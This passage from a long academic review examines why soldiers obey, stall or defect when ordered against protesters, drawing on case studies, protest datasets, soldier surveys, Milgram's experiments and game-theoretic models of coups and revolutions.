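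The revolt spread and many soldiers left, but the Carnegie Endowment (2015) concluded that neither desertions nor the much rarer defections to the opposition had significantly weakened the army or its chain of command. Soldiers left individually, and there were no mutinies. The authorities tightened their controls and raised material rewards. They also spread a sectarian story that made soldiers distrust each other, so a disaffected officer did not know whom he could safely approach. Carnegie found that sectarianism had not been a major driver of desertion.

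Syria's army is a problem for the simple version of the ethnic argument. Nepstad reports that Sunnis made up 74 per cent of the population and Alawites 11 per cent, yet Alawites held over 90 per cent of the senior security and officer posts. From these figures, one would expect a Sunni army to abandon its commanders. It did not, apparently because soldiers must trust one another to defect together. Shaposhnikov had faced the same obstacle at Yazov's briefing.

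The political scientist Holger Albrecht reached a similar view of Bahrain, as reported in the American University in Cairo's *Syria, Yemen and Bahrain Show Patrimonial Military Not Always "Loyal"*. Many scholars attribute the absence of defections to the Sunni faith shared by the army and the royal family. Albrecht gives more weight to the army's complex organisation, which included many foreign mercenaries, and to the monitoring of soldiers during the uprising. If he and the Carnegie Endowment are right, rulers can keep armies firing even when the soldiers don't much like them, provided that no soldier can find out what the others think.

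Assad's army lasted until December 2024, when it fell apart in under two weeks during a rebel offensive. A scholar coding Syria in 2015 would have classed the army as loyal, but by 2025 the same case might be coded as a collapse that took thirteen years. McLauchlin's warning about loyalty that depends on expectations looks sounder after 2024 than it did in the middle of the war, though he had counted Syria's favoured group among the reliable.

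### What comparison can and cannot settle

Comparative studies consider far more possible explanations than countries. Nepstad lists ten influences but compares three Arab states, and Barany asks well over a dozen questions but sketches four cases. With so few cases, almost any outcome has several possible causes that occur together, as in Alpha's record.

The preference for dramatic cases also leaves out many countries. Bellin notes that many Arab rulers never faced a mass uprising in 2011, and her theory of when armies shoot protesters does not cover them. Taylor's work on the 1990s helps correct this because he set out to study coups that did not occur.

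Explanations of defection also risk being circular. A theory that forces defect when a regime is weak is hard to refute if the best sign of weakness is that the forces defected. Nepstad partly avoids this by using foreign reactions, which observers can record beforehand. They can also record crowd size and how an army promotes its officers. But soldiers' own sense of whether the regime would last is usually known only from what they said later, once they knew whether it had.

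The cases also influence one another. Bellin stresses that Egyptians copied Tunisians, which violates the assumption of independent cases that most comparisons rely on. Rulers and officers learn from earlier cases too. Burma's generals knew in 2007 what had happened to Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator whose own army had abandoned him, and Krenz knew in 1989 about that year's crackdown in Beijing. A rule that held in 1989 may therefore have stopped holding partly because people noticed it.

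Bellin gives up on prediction and settles for what her colleague Grzegorz Ekiert called "portable insight". Barany is more hopeful and thinks a well-informed analyst can make a highly educated guess. The evidence here supports a narrower claim. An analyst using these theories would have had decent odds of predicting what happened in Bahrain and Tunisia, where nearly every factor pointed the same way. They would have misjudged the Stasi, and their prediction for Alpha in August 1991 would have depended on which author they had read.

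## Statistical studies and surveys of soldiers

Comparative case studies cover too few countries to show which of a dozen possible causes mattered most. Some political scientists have therefore looked for patterns across hundreds of protest campaigns, while others have asked soldiers what they would do if ordered to fire. The campaign figures depend on judgements similar to those historians make, which coders have reduced to a yes or a no, so they are less firm than they look.

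### How a protest campaign becomes a row of data

The best-known collection of campaigns is NAVCO. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) introduced its first version, with 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The paper defined a campaign as a continuous series of observable tactics in pursuit of a political aim. A campaign could last days or years but, unlike a riot, had to have recognisable leaders. Nearly all the campaigns tried to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state.

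Each campaign appears once, in the year when it had the most participants, or in its final year if the numbers are unknown. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. It counts as a limited success if it won significant concessions but missed its aim, and otherwise as a failure.

The coders recorded defection as yes or no. They counted "large-scale, systematic breakdowns in the execution of a regime's orders" at any time up to the end of the campaign, and ignored routine desertion by individuals. Leipzig might not meet this definition. Stephan and Chenoweth thought that in many of the European revolutions of 1989 civilians and officials changed their loyalties while the security forces did not defect, but Nepstad describes large-scale defections in East Germany that year.

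### What a 46-fold effect means

Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They estimated that a nonviolent campaign was 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defected. A violent campaign was about twice as likely to succeed if they defected, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The 46-fold increase applies to the odds of success against failure, not to the probability of success. If one campaign in five succeeds without defection, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 46.5 gives odds of about 11.6 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance of success. In this example, defection makes success between four and five times as likely, which is still a very large effect.

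The estimated odds ratio of 46 seems to depend on very few campaigns. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Leaving the model's other variables aside, the ratio then implies that defections occurred in only about 2 per cent of the failed ones. The sample contained 94 nonviolent campaigns, and probably fewer than half of them failed, so 2 per cent is roughly one campaign. If the coders had found defections in three failed campaigns instead of one, the estimate would have fallen to about a third of its size.

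Beijing in 1989 shows how much the definition of defection matters. Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into the city, but other commanders went, so his refusal was presumably too small to count as a systematic breakdown. A definition that counts only large breakdowns leaves out the refusals that rulers worked around. Most of those failed, so leaving them out raises the apparent success rate.

In the same figures, nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any major defection. In a later book (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan estimated a smaller effect, with major defections making an uprising 60 per cent more likely to succeed (cited in Grewal's *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, 2023). A rise in the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent would fit that estimate, but would multiply the odds of success by only four.

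Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their dataset probably omits many nonviolent movements that governments crushed early, because large, mature campaigns attract the most reporting. They also wrote that their design could not establish causality, because it did not account for the order of events.

### Later datasets and finer categories

Later versions fixed some of these problems. The *NAVCO 2.0 Dataset* has a separate record for each year of 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006 and corrects several coding errors. Version 2.1 extends the period to 2013 and adds the Arab uprisings, bringing the total to 389 campaigns. *Days of Rage*, by Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis, presents version 3.0, which contains more than 100,000 hand-coded events but covers only 21 countries between 1991 and 2012.

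More frequent records do not help if coders disagree about what defection is. One study found defection in thirteen Soviet republics, while NAVCO 2.0 found it in two. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) argue that earlier evidence was "limited and mixed" partly because researchers had lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. When they separated these kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, speak up for the opposition or withdraw their support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching were more likely during violent campaigns. A follow-up by Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, presents a new dataset.

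Their result fits Moscow and East Germany well. Both crowds were largely peaceful, most of the officers who held back were stalling, and hardly anyone changed sides. It also suggests why a single yes-or-no measure of disloyalty can show no effect. If peaceful protest makes some kinds of disloyalty more common and others rarer, the two effects partly cancel out when all kinds are counted together.

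Datasets on defection can repeat errors already present in the accounts they are coded from. Political scientists often cite Tunisia in 2011 as a model of military defection. But New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* describes the army's refusal to follow orders as a rumour, which many people in the opposition and even in the government believed because it was plausible. Grewal, who has surveyed Tunisian officers, also writes that the president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, probably never asked the army to fire. If so, the army held its fire without having been ordered to shoot, and it affected events partly because people believed it had refused.

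Defection can also affect what happens after a revolution succeeds. Sean Paul Ashley, using data on nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013, found that defection by security forces made later coups and civil wars significantly more likely and left the new governments less democratic. He argues that defectors have the motives and the weapons to destabilise whatever follows. Madagascar's colonel, who became president six days after refusing orders, is an extreme example.

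### Predicting who will defect

Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defections than violent ones, because soldiers risk less by defecting to people who are not trying to kill them. Their data did not confirm this. In a model of 267 campaigns, nonviolence had a coefficient of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.28. With the model's other variables at zero, this gives a 26 per cent chance of a major defection in a nonviolent campaign and 19 per cent in a violent one, but the margin of error includes no difference.

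Studies have found stronger results for the structure of the security forces. Rulers who fear a coup often set up rival forces to watch each other, as Soviet leaders did with the KGB and the Interior Ministry's troops. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found that defection was more likely where rulers had taken a broad set of precautions against coups. Neu (2018) found that an army was more likely to defect when a dictator had made it less effective, for instance by basing promotions on loyalty or splitting it into factions. Measures that make a coup harder can therefore make a mass uprising more dangerous for the ruler.

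*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) argues that the number of rival forces matters less than the reason for having them. India has many separate forces, but it needs some for a conventional war with Pakistan and others for fighting insurgents, and its risk of a coup is low. Specialised forces have better training and equipment, so their members expect to win and have less reason to leave. Dworschak's statistical model supports this. According to Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, moderate specialisation lowers the estimated likelihood of defection from 76 to 14 per cent.

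The 76 per cent figure is far above the rates in Stephan and Chenoweth's data, so it probably applies to a country already at high risk, not a typical one. Dworschak also defines defection narrowly, counting soldiers only if they break away from the state's forces and actively side with the opposition. By that standard Alpha's officers did not defect, and neither did Straßenburg or Jäger. Of the men in Moscow and East Germany who held back, only Yevdokimov, with his six tanks, clearly qualifies.

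The theory's prediction for Moscow is also unclear. The KGB watched the army, which should have made defection more likely, but Alpha was a highly specialised unit, which should have made it less likely.

Many scholars expect conscripts to defect more readily than professionals, and Grewal describes this as a seemingly well-established finding. But in his own survey of Algerian soldiers, conscription alone had no effect. He suspects the survey missed the poorest conscripts, who had no internet access and the most reason to be unhappy.

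### When soldiers leave a ruler who is already losing

Dworschak's explanation of defection is also a good reason to doubt the 46-fold estimate. He argues that soldiers try not to end up on the losing side, so they leave when they expect the ruler to fall. If so, the ruler's approaching defeat causes the defections that appear to have caused it. Ten invented campaigns can illustrate this reverse causation.

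| Campaigns | Was the ruler already losing? | Did the forces defect? | Did the campaign succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | Yes | No | Yes |
| F | No | Yes | No |
| G, H, I, J | No | No | No |

The soldiers made no difference to any outcome in the table. Every ruler who was already losing fell, including the one in campaign E, whose forces stayed loyal, and every secure ruler survived, including the one in campaign F, whose forces defected. But an analyst who sees only the last two columns will find that four of the five campaigns with defection succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. The odds of success are 4 to 1 with defection and 1 to 4 without it, an odds ratio of 16.

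Adding the second column to the analysis corrects this error but may introduce the opposite one. Suppose the rulers in campaigns A to D were losing because everyone in the capital expected the troops to hold back. That expectation might have led ministers to resign and more people to protest. The soldiers would then have brought the rulers down before any soldier disobeyed, but an analyst who compared only losing rulers would wrongly conclude that the soldiers had not mattered.

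In August 1991, the coup could still have succeeded when Alpha's officers told Karpukhin they would not attack, but it was already failing when Samsonov declared himself neutral in Leningrad. In a dataset with one entry per campaign, both would count toward a single "yes" for defection. The Syrian army's collapse in the last two weeks of Assad's rule would probably count as a defection too, although he was by then losing a war.

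### Attempts to establish what came first

More precise dates are the most direct way to help distinguish defections that bring down a ruler from those that happen because soldiers already expect the ruler to fall. With yearly records, an analyst can check whether defection in one year precedes success in the next. That works for long campaigns, but the Moscow coup lasted three days, and the Wall opened only a month after the Leipzig march. Daily records would help, but only in the few countries that NAVCO 3.0 covers. Even perfect dates would show only when soldiers acted, not when they began to expect the ruler to fall.

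Another approach uses features that a country had long before the protests, such as conscription or rival security forces, because a ruler's troubles during the protests cannot have caused them. If such a feature makes defection more likely, and campaigns succeed more often where it exists, an analyst can attribute the extra successes to defection, provided the feature affects success in no other way. Statisticians call such a feature an instrumental variable.

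Rival forces and conscription both fail this condition. Rival forces provoke defection, but according to Dworschak they also make an army worse at controlling an uprising, so campaigns might succeed more often even if every soldier stayed loyal. Conscription has a similar problem, because protesters consider how the army will respond before they go out. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, point out that scholars have paid surprisingly little attention to these expectations. If more people turn out because they trust conscripts not to shoot, conscription can help a campaign without any conscript disobeying.

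Stephan and Chenoweth supplemented their statistics with case studies of East Timor, the Philippines and Burma, each of which had experienced both violent and nonviolent resistance. Case studies can show the order of events that a dataset omits, but they again leave researchers with more explanations than cases.

Experiments avoid reverse causation. Researchers randomly choose which soldiers hear which information, so they know that the information came first and that nothing else determined who received it. They cannot randomly assign orders to shoot, so the experiments measure what soldiers say rather than how they respond to such orders.

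### Surveys in Tunisia and Algeria

Grewal asked 72 retired senior officers in Tunisia how they would respond to an order to fire on protesters. In his summary for the website Good Authority, he reports that officers from the country's neglected interior were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters as officers from the coast. Many protests begin in the interior, so these officers would have faced people from their own regions. Officers who felt that the government gave the military too little influence were also more supportive of defection.

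With 72 respondents, a few different answers could have changed these ratios considerably. The officers were also retired, so they could no longer be ordered to fire. Their country celebrated its army for siding with the revolution, so it was probably harder for them to say they would have fired than to say they would have refused.

Grewal's Algerian survey was much larger, and he ran it during the protests. Crowds marched every Friday from 22 February 2019 until the COVID-19 lockdown in March 2020, at first against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, who resigned on 2 April 2019, and later against the generals who had pushed him out. Surveying soldiers in person would have put interviewers in danger, so from April 2019 to February 2020 Grewal bought Facebook advertisements inviting Algerians to take an academic survey about politics. Some went to all users in the country and others to those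 Facebook had classified as interested in the military.

Of the 18,744 people who took part, 3,993 said they had served. To screen out impostors, Grewal asked whether a sergeant or a corporal ranked higher, and 72 per cent of the self-described soldiers answered correctly, compared with 37 per cent of the civilians. He excluded everyone who got it wrong, along with people whose answers were inconsistent, such as conscripts who claimed to be officers. This left 2,235 respondents. About a third said they were still serving, and only 70 were senior officers.

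The central question was "Do you think the military would agree or refuse to repress the protesters?" Of the respondents, 73.5 per cent thought it would refuse, 10.5 per cent thought it would agree, and the rest were neutral. Grewal asked about the military rather than the respondent because soldiers might not want to admit that they would disobey orders or hurt people. He also thought that soldiers base their decisions partly on what they expect others to do, an idea that formal models develop.

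He included a randomised experiment for the first 1,659 respondents. Before the question, some read a reminder of a fact about the protests and a control group read nothing. Each group had about 330 people.

| Reminder | Effect on expectations that the military would hold back |
|---|---|
| Protesters chant that the army and the people are brothers | Up about 10 points among conscripts, down about 8 among volunteers |
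| The opposition wants democratic control of the armed forces | Down, but only among officers |
| Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, is concerned about the protests | Down about 7 points |
| The United Nations supports a democratic transition | None |

Conscripts and volunteers reacted to the chant in opposite ways. Grewal suggests that it reminded conscripts of what they had in common with the crowd, whereas volunteers, who had chosen a military career, may have thought about how they differed from it. An appeal that works on an army of conscripts could therefore backfire with professionals like Alpha's officers. The estimates come from subgroups of a few hundred people at most, and reading a single sentence on a screen is a weak substitute for hearing a crowd chant it in the street.

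Outside the experiment, respondents who thought the protests were completely nonviolent were about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint. Among senior officers the gap was about 35 points. Respondents who opposed the army's 1992 coup, which led to a civil war, were also slightly more likely to expect restraint. These are correlations, and soldiers who sympathised with the protesters may have been more inclined to see them as peaceful.

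Facebook users are not a random sample of the Algerian army, and Grewal does not claim that they are. Answers to the ranking question suggest that many of the self-described soldiers may not have served, and a civilian could have guessed the right answer. But nobody outside the army could have drawn a better sample, because the authorities held the local partner of another survey project under house arrest for more than a year for polling Algerians before the protests.

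### American troops and unlawful orders

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops about disobedience more generally between 13 and 30 June 2025. UMass Amherst (2025) states that 80 per cent of them understood their duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even when their orders violated these standards. According to Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and a superior's order is no defence.

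According to Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, 9 per cent of respondents said they would "obey any order", 9 per cent did not know, and 2 per cent had no comment. The 80 per cent figure appears to cover all the remaining respondents.

Some questions let soldiers answer in their own words, which makes it harder for them to simply choose the approved answer. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) reports that just over 40 per cent gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey. Harming civilians was the most common example, named by 26 per cent of all respondents, and another 15 per cent named other violations such as torturing prisoners. Those who did not mention civilians might still refuse an order to harm them, but most respondents could not or would not name any order they would refuse.

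The examples are also the easy cases. A soldier who knows he must not torture a prisoner may not know whether he may push a crowd back with a rifle butt or arrest a legislator. In Leipzig, Moscow and Seoul, superiors assigned tasks such as clearing a road or entering a building, and the violence would have come later.

Just Security's *What do future U.S. generals think about dissent, disobedience and resignation* reports on an earlier survey of officers at American war colleges, who were lieutenant colonels and colonels, or their naval equivalents, with about 20 years of service. Just over 87 per cent thought senior officers could, in certain circumstances, disobey a lawful order from civilians that they considered immoral or unwise. Officers who are willing to disobey are therefore not necessarily willing to protect the law, since they could use the same discretion against an elected government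 whose lawful policies they disliked.

### From stated intentions to conduct

None of these surveys followed the same soldiers from a questionnaire to a real order, so nobody knows how many would have done what they said. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the Human Security Lab, wrote that whether the American troops would actually disobey was "a murkier question."

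In Algeria the army held back, as most respondents had expected, and only one protester died in a year of demonstrations. This gives the survey limited support, because the generals never sent the army against the protesters. In Tunisia, the president asked the military in May 2017 to defend an oil site against protesters, and ten days later soldiers let them in to shut down the pump. This fits what many retired officers told Grewal, although letting people close a pump is much easier than refusing an order to shoot them.

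Surveys were a worse guide to behavior in Russia in 1993. Half of the officers in one poll said they would have disobeyed, but most of the men Yeltsin ordered into Moscow went. This comparison is also rough, because the two groups were different people. Declarations of loyalty were no more reliable. About half of Leipzig's militiamen stayed at home after a commander's letter had promised that his men would fight.

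Surveys probably overstate open refusal, because soldiers risk nothing by answering that they would refuse. They provide very little information about stalling, because hardly any soldiers plan in advance to use excuses such as a fuel shortage. Surveys are most useful for comparing groups within one sample, such as conscripts and volunteers, where everyone has the same incentive to give a flattering answer.

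### When peers refuse first

Questionnaires also cannot reproduce the effect of seeing a comrade refuse. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested something close to this effect at Yale University in the early 1960s. He told participants that they were giving a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers, rising to 450 volts, while an experimenter instructed them to continue. The shocks were fake, and the stranger was an actor. When participants gave the shocks on their own, 26 out of 40 continued to the maximum voltage.

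In one variation of Milgram's experiment, the participant sat beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of the 40 participants continued to the end. This is one of the largest effects in Milgram's series, and it suggests that seeing peers refuse can lead people who already have doubts to refuse too.

There are good reasons for caution about Milgram's results. Each variation had only 40 participants. Gina Perry, a psychologist who worked through Milgram's archive, found that many of his subjects suspected the shocks were not real, and so risked little whether they obeyed or stopped. The actors also faced no penalty for refusing, so participants learned that stopping was safe as well as that others disapproved. A soldier may instead see a comrade punished for refusing.

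A partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger in 2009 found that seeing a peer refuse had a much weaker effect. After a single peer stopped at 90 volts, 63 per cent of participants were still willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 70 per cent of those who had seen nobody refuse, a difference that was not statistically significant. Burger used one refuser where Milgram had used two, and his refuser stopped before the victim had begun to demand release. One early refusal may look like an individual's squeamishness, which would fit Xu's experience in Beijing better than that of Alpha's officers, who reportedly heard one another decline.

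## Formal models of obedience, refusal and collapse

A soldier who sees a comrade refuse may conclude that the order is wrong. He also learns that one fewer man will carry it out, which makes the operation more likely to fail and riskier for him to join. Formal models of defection concentrate on this second effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates it with soldiers waiting for a battle, each of whom has more reason to run the more he fears defeat. If they all reason this way, they will lose the battle.

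### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh applied similar reasoning to coups. He sees them as coordination games, "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier scholars had treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Singh collected data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants, mostly in Ghana.

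Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they supported, according to the historian Danny Orbach's review *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers' lives. Singh models this with a game called the battle of the sexes, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. In the usual version, two people prefer different entertainments for the evening, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. Likewise, an officer may dislike the plotters and still prefer joining them to fighting other soldiers.

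Plotters therefore try to convince every unit that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact". He told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that such claims are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations". The claim is more believable from a general than from a captain. In April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó appeared in a dawn video with soldiers behind him. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh thought the soldiers carried little weight because they were low-ranking.

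### When joining an attack pays

Beliefs can outweigh preferences, for example when a unit must decide whether to join an attack and its reward depends on whether the attack succeeds.

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unit joins | Gains a | Loses c |
| Unit refuses | Loses d | Gains b |

If the unit puts the chance of success at p, joining is worth pa − (1 − p)c on average, and refusing is worth (1 − p)b − pd. Joining is better when p(a + d) is larger than (1 − p)(b + c). Rearranging gives the threshold:

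p > (b + c) / (a + b + c + d)

Suppose that a = 2 (a promotion), b = 1 (the winners' thanks), c = 3 (dismissal) and d = 4 (a court martial for disobedience). The threshold is 4/10, or 0.4, so a unit that thinks the odds are even will join. Now suppose the officers come to fear that a new government would prosecute them for killing civilians, which raises c to 9. The threshold rises to 10/16, or 0.625, and the unit refuses at the same even odds, although its opinion of the two sides has not changed.

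The formula also gives a rough idea of what Alpha's officers could have learned from Vilnius. If they expected their superiors to disown them even after a successful attack, joining would no longer bring a reward. Lowering a from 2 to −1, with the other values unchanged, raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.57.

The chance of success depends on what other units do. The plan for the White House needed four forces to move together. If the attack fails whenever one of them stays away, and each decides independently, a unit with a threshold of 0.4 will attack only if it thinks each of the other three is at least 74 per cent likely to join, or 85 per cent if its threshold is 0.625. All four forces could be fairly willing to attack and still hold back because none was sure enough of the others.

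The same units with the same payoffs can therefore reach either of two stable outcomes. They all join if each expects the others to join, and they all stay away if each expects the others to stay away. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no unit can do better by changing course alone.

### Postponements, broadcasts and crowds

A postponement can move units from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose officers start the evening thinking there is a 60 per cent chance that the other units are firm, in which case the attack will succeed. Firm units postpone 30 per cent of the time, for reasons such as traffic, and wavering units postpone 60 per cent of the time. Each delay is then twice as likely if the others are wavering, so it halves the odds of success. The officers' estimate falls to 43 per cent after the first delay and 27 per cent after the second. If they need at least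 a 40 per cent chance of success to attack, they would attack after one postponement but not after two.

Yeltsin said the start of the assault was delayed four times that night. In the example, four delays would lower the estimate to 9 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because several delays with the same cause provide little more evidence than one. Yeltsin also said that Alpha's refusal caused the delays. If he was right, the delays could have spread Alpha's doubts to units that had not heard about the refusal.

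Television reached all the units at once, so an officer who saw a broadcast could assume that his colleagues had seen it too. At the Emergency Committee's press conference Yanayev was visibly shaking, and an American diplomat recalled in an account published by the Carnegie Endowment that the embassy did not think the outcome looked at all clear. Although the plotters controlled state television, its 3 p.m. news on 20 August reported what Yeltsin's side had been doing. The Moscow Times' *How I Remember the Putsch* (2018) attributes this to a young newsreader who took the risk because the authorities were not monitoring her.

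Singh's chapter on August 1991 deals with a hard case for theories based on military strength, because the coup failed even though the top commanders supported it. In Orbach's summary, Yeltsin's side spread the impression that the plotters were decrepit and that officers were deserting them in large numbers. In this account, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack. Kobets's staff did exaggerate the defection of a few tanks, and the Defence Ministry panicked, which supports the claim that Yeltsin's side spread this impression. The claim about why the plotters cancelled the attack goes further than the testimony, which points to the size of the crowd.

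The coordination account explains why the army's dislike of Yeltsin did not help the plotters. Viktor Baranets, then a Defence Ministry spokesman, told The Christian Science Monitor that the army hated Yeltsin and failed to support the committee only because it feared civil war. A theory that treats coups as elections would have predicted that such officers would back the committee.

The crowd is harder to reconcile with Singh's argument. In an article for Good Authority, he argued that popular opinion has no effect on whether coups succeed and that officers rarely consider how civilians will react. But witnesses from both sides in Moscow named the crowd as the main obstacle. The threshold may explain how both claims could be true, because a crowd can stop an attack without changing any officer's politics. It lowers the chance of success by blocking the route, and it worsens the consequences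 of having joined a failed attack by making a massacre likely. Orbach's summary of the book is compatible with this explanation, since it says civilians can matter when they are able to strongly influence officers.

### Why stalling is so common

The two-by-two example leaves out stalling, which is what most officers in Moscow did. Suppose that stalling has a payoff of -1 if the attack succeeds, because superiors are annoyed but can prove nothing, and 0 if it fails. If the other payoffs stay the same, joining is now best only when the chance of success is above 0.5, open refusal is best only when it is below 0.25, and stalling is best in between.

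If fear of prosecution raises c to 9 again, the upper limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the lower one stays at 0.25, so the extra fear produces more stalling but no more open refusal. The numbers are invented, but the result fits a record in which many KGB officers let their orders lapse and very few told a superior no. Stalling can stop an attack about as well as refusal, since a plan that needs four forces at midnight fails if one of them is late.

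### The Leipzig marches as an information cascade

The economist and political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied the protesters' side, where people in Leipzig had to decide each week whether to march. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) she counts thirteen consecutive Mondays of demonstrations between 25 September and 18 December 1989.

| Date in 1989 | Approximate turnout | What happened |
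|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | People gathered with banners at the Church of St Nicholas |
| 25 September | 5,000 | Police let the march pass |
| 2 October | 8,000 to 20,000 | Police used truncheons, dogs and water cannon |
| 9 October | More than 70,000 | Police gave up the plan to break up the march |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | Turnout peaked three days before the Wall opened |

The first figure comes from Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, which counts the 4 September gathering as a Monday demonstration. Lohmann, however, starts her series three weeks later.

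In Lohmann's theory, citizens learn from the turnout at protests. Each citizen knows how badly the state has treated him, but not whether others have fared as badly. The angriest people march first, and onlookers learn little from them because such people would march under almost any government. When people with moderate views join, onlookers infer that discontent is widespread, and some join the following week. How much they learn depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations. Everyone in the city learned much more from seventy thousand marchers after a day of threats and early school closures than they would have from the same number on an ordinary Monday.

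Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) follows 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles up to 1991. She describes them as an informational cascade that publicly revealed the malign nature of the regime and so undermined it. Economists often use the term more narrowly, for people who copy others and ignore what they know themselves, but her marchers add their own knowledge to what the public knows. Her theory also explains why the marches later died away slowly, which anger alone would explain less well. Once everyone knew how everyone else felt, people had little left to learn from another demonstration.

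Lohmann studies the marchers, but the police and the militia could also learn from the turnout. The militiamen who met no rowdies on 2 October were learning the same thing as the onlookers. A Stasi man quoted in Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993) thought the Stasi had feared the people more than the people had reason to fear the Stasi.

Her 1997 article also shows that the motives of self-interested people may not be enough to predict whether they rebel. Ten people each have a private cost of protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If at least three protest, the regime falls, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. A person protests if the cost is lower than the chance that his or her own participation will make the difference. With the same people, costs and prize, there are three solutions. In the first, nobody protests and the regime survives. In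 the second, each person protests with a probability of about 3.6 per cent, and the regime has about a 0.5 per cent chance of falling. In the third, these figures are about 28 per cent and 57 per cent.

Lohmann used the example against Opp, Voss and Gern, who had argued in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) that people marched because they overestimated their own influence. Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers late in 1990, and many said they had believed their actions would matter. Lohmann replied that this belief may have been accurate, and that people who know their revolution succeeded are unreliable sources on what they expected beforehand.

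### Hidden preferences

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argues that revolutions surprise nearly everybody, including the revolutionaries, because people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In his account, a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition. In *Now out of Never*, his article on the revolutions of 1989, he argues that East Europeans misled even themselves about the prospects of an uprising, because their silence made governments they despised look invincible.

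The same logic applies when a commander asks ten officers in turn whether they will attack. Each officer has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must refuse before he refuses too. If the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, only the first officer refuses. If one of the officers with a threshold of 2 has a threshold of 1 instead, all ten refuse, because each refusal meets the next officer's threshold. Even an observer who knew the officers well would probably not notice the difference between the two groups.

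Officers who hid their doubts at Yazov's briefing, as Shaposhnikov did, were in this position. The KGB's informers in the army made the problem worse, because officers who hid their doubts from informers also hid them from colleagues who felt the same. Surveillance helped the plotters by keeping doubters apart, but it also meant they could put little trust in the high command's agreement.

Hidden preferences mislead rulers too. Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma", in which repression reduces information about discontent and so leaves the ruler less secure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to examine whether the dilemma is real. The planners in Leipzig expected fewer marchers than came, so they had at least underestimated the discontent.

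### Motivating the people who repress

A ruler facing an uprising can promise rewards and threaten punishments, but he can deliver neither if he falls. In the worked example, promotions raise a and courts martial raise d, and a unit discounts both by the chance that the ruler survives. When fear of prosecution has raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.625, he can bring it back to 0.4 by raising a + d from 6 to 15. He would be promising or threatening two and a half times as much when soldiers have begun to doubt his promises. A bonus of 3.6, paid on the spot to every unit that joins, would have the same effect. The cash would keep its value whoever wins, although a unit could take it and then stall.

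In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu (2018) model repression as a coordination game that arises among a ruler's agents once dissent has grown strong enough. When dissent is weak, the ruler does not need many agents to act together. In the coordination game, agents disobey if they believe that others will not comply, and a leader who anticipates this is less likely to order repression. Dragu and Lupu call this the "logic of expectations" and add it to two more familiar restraints, the fear of sanctions and the belief that repression is wrong. They find that it has the greatest potential to restrain repression in regimes between democracy and full autocracy.

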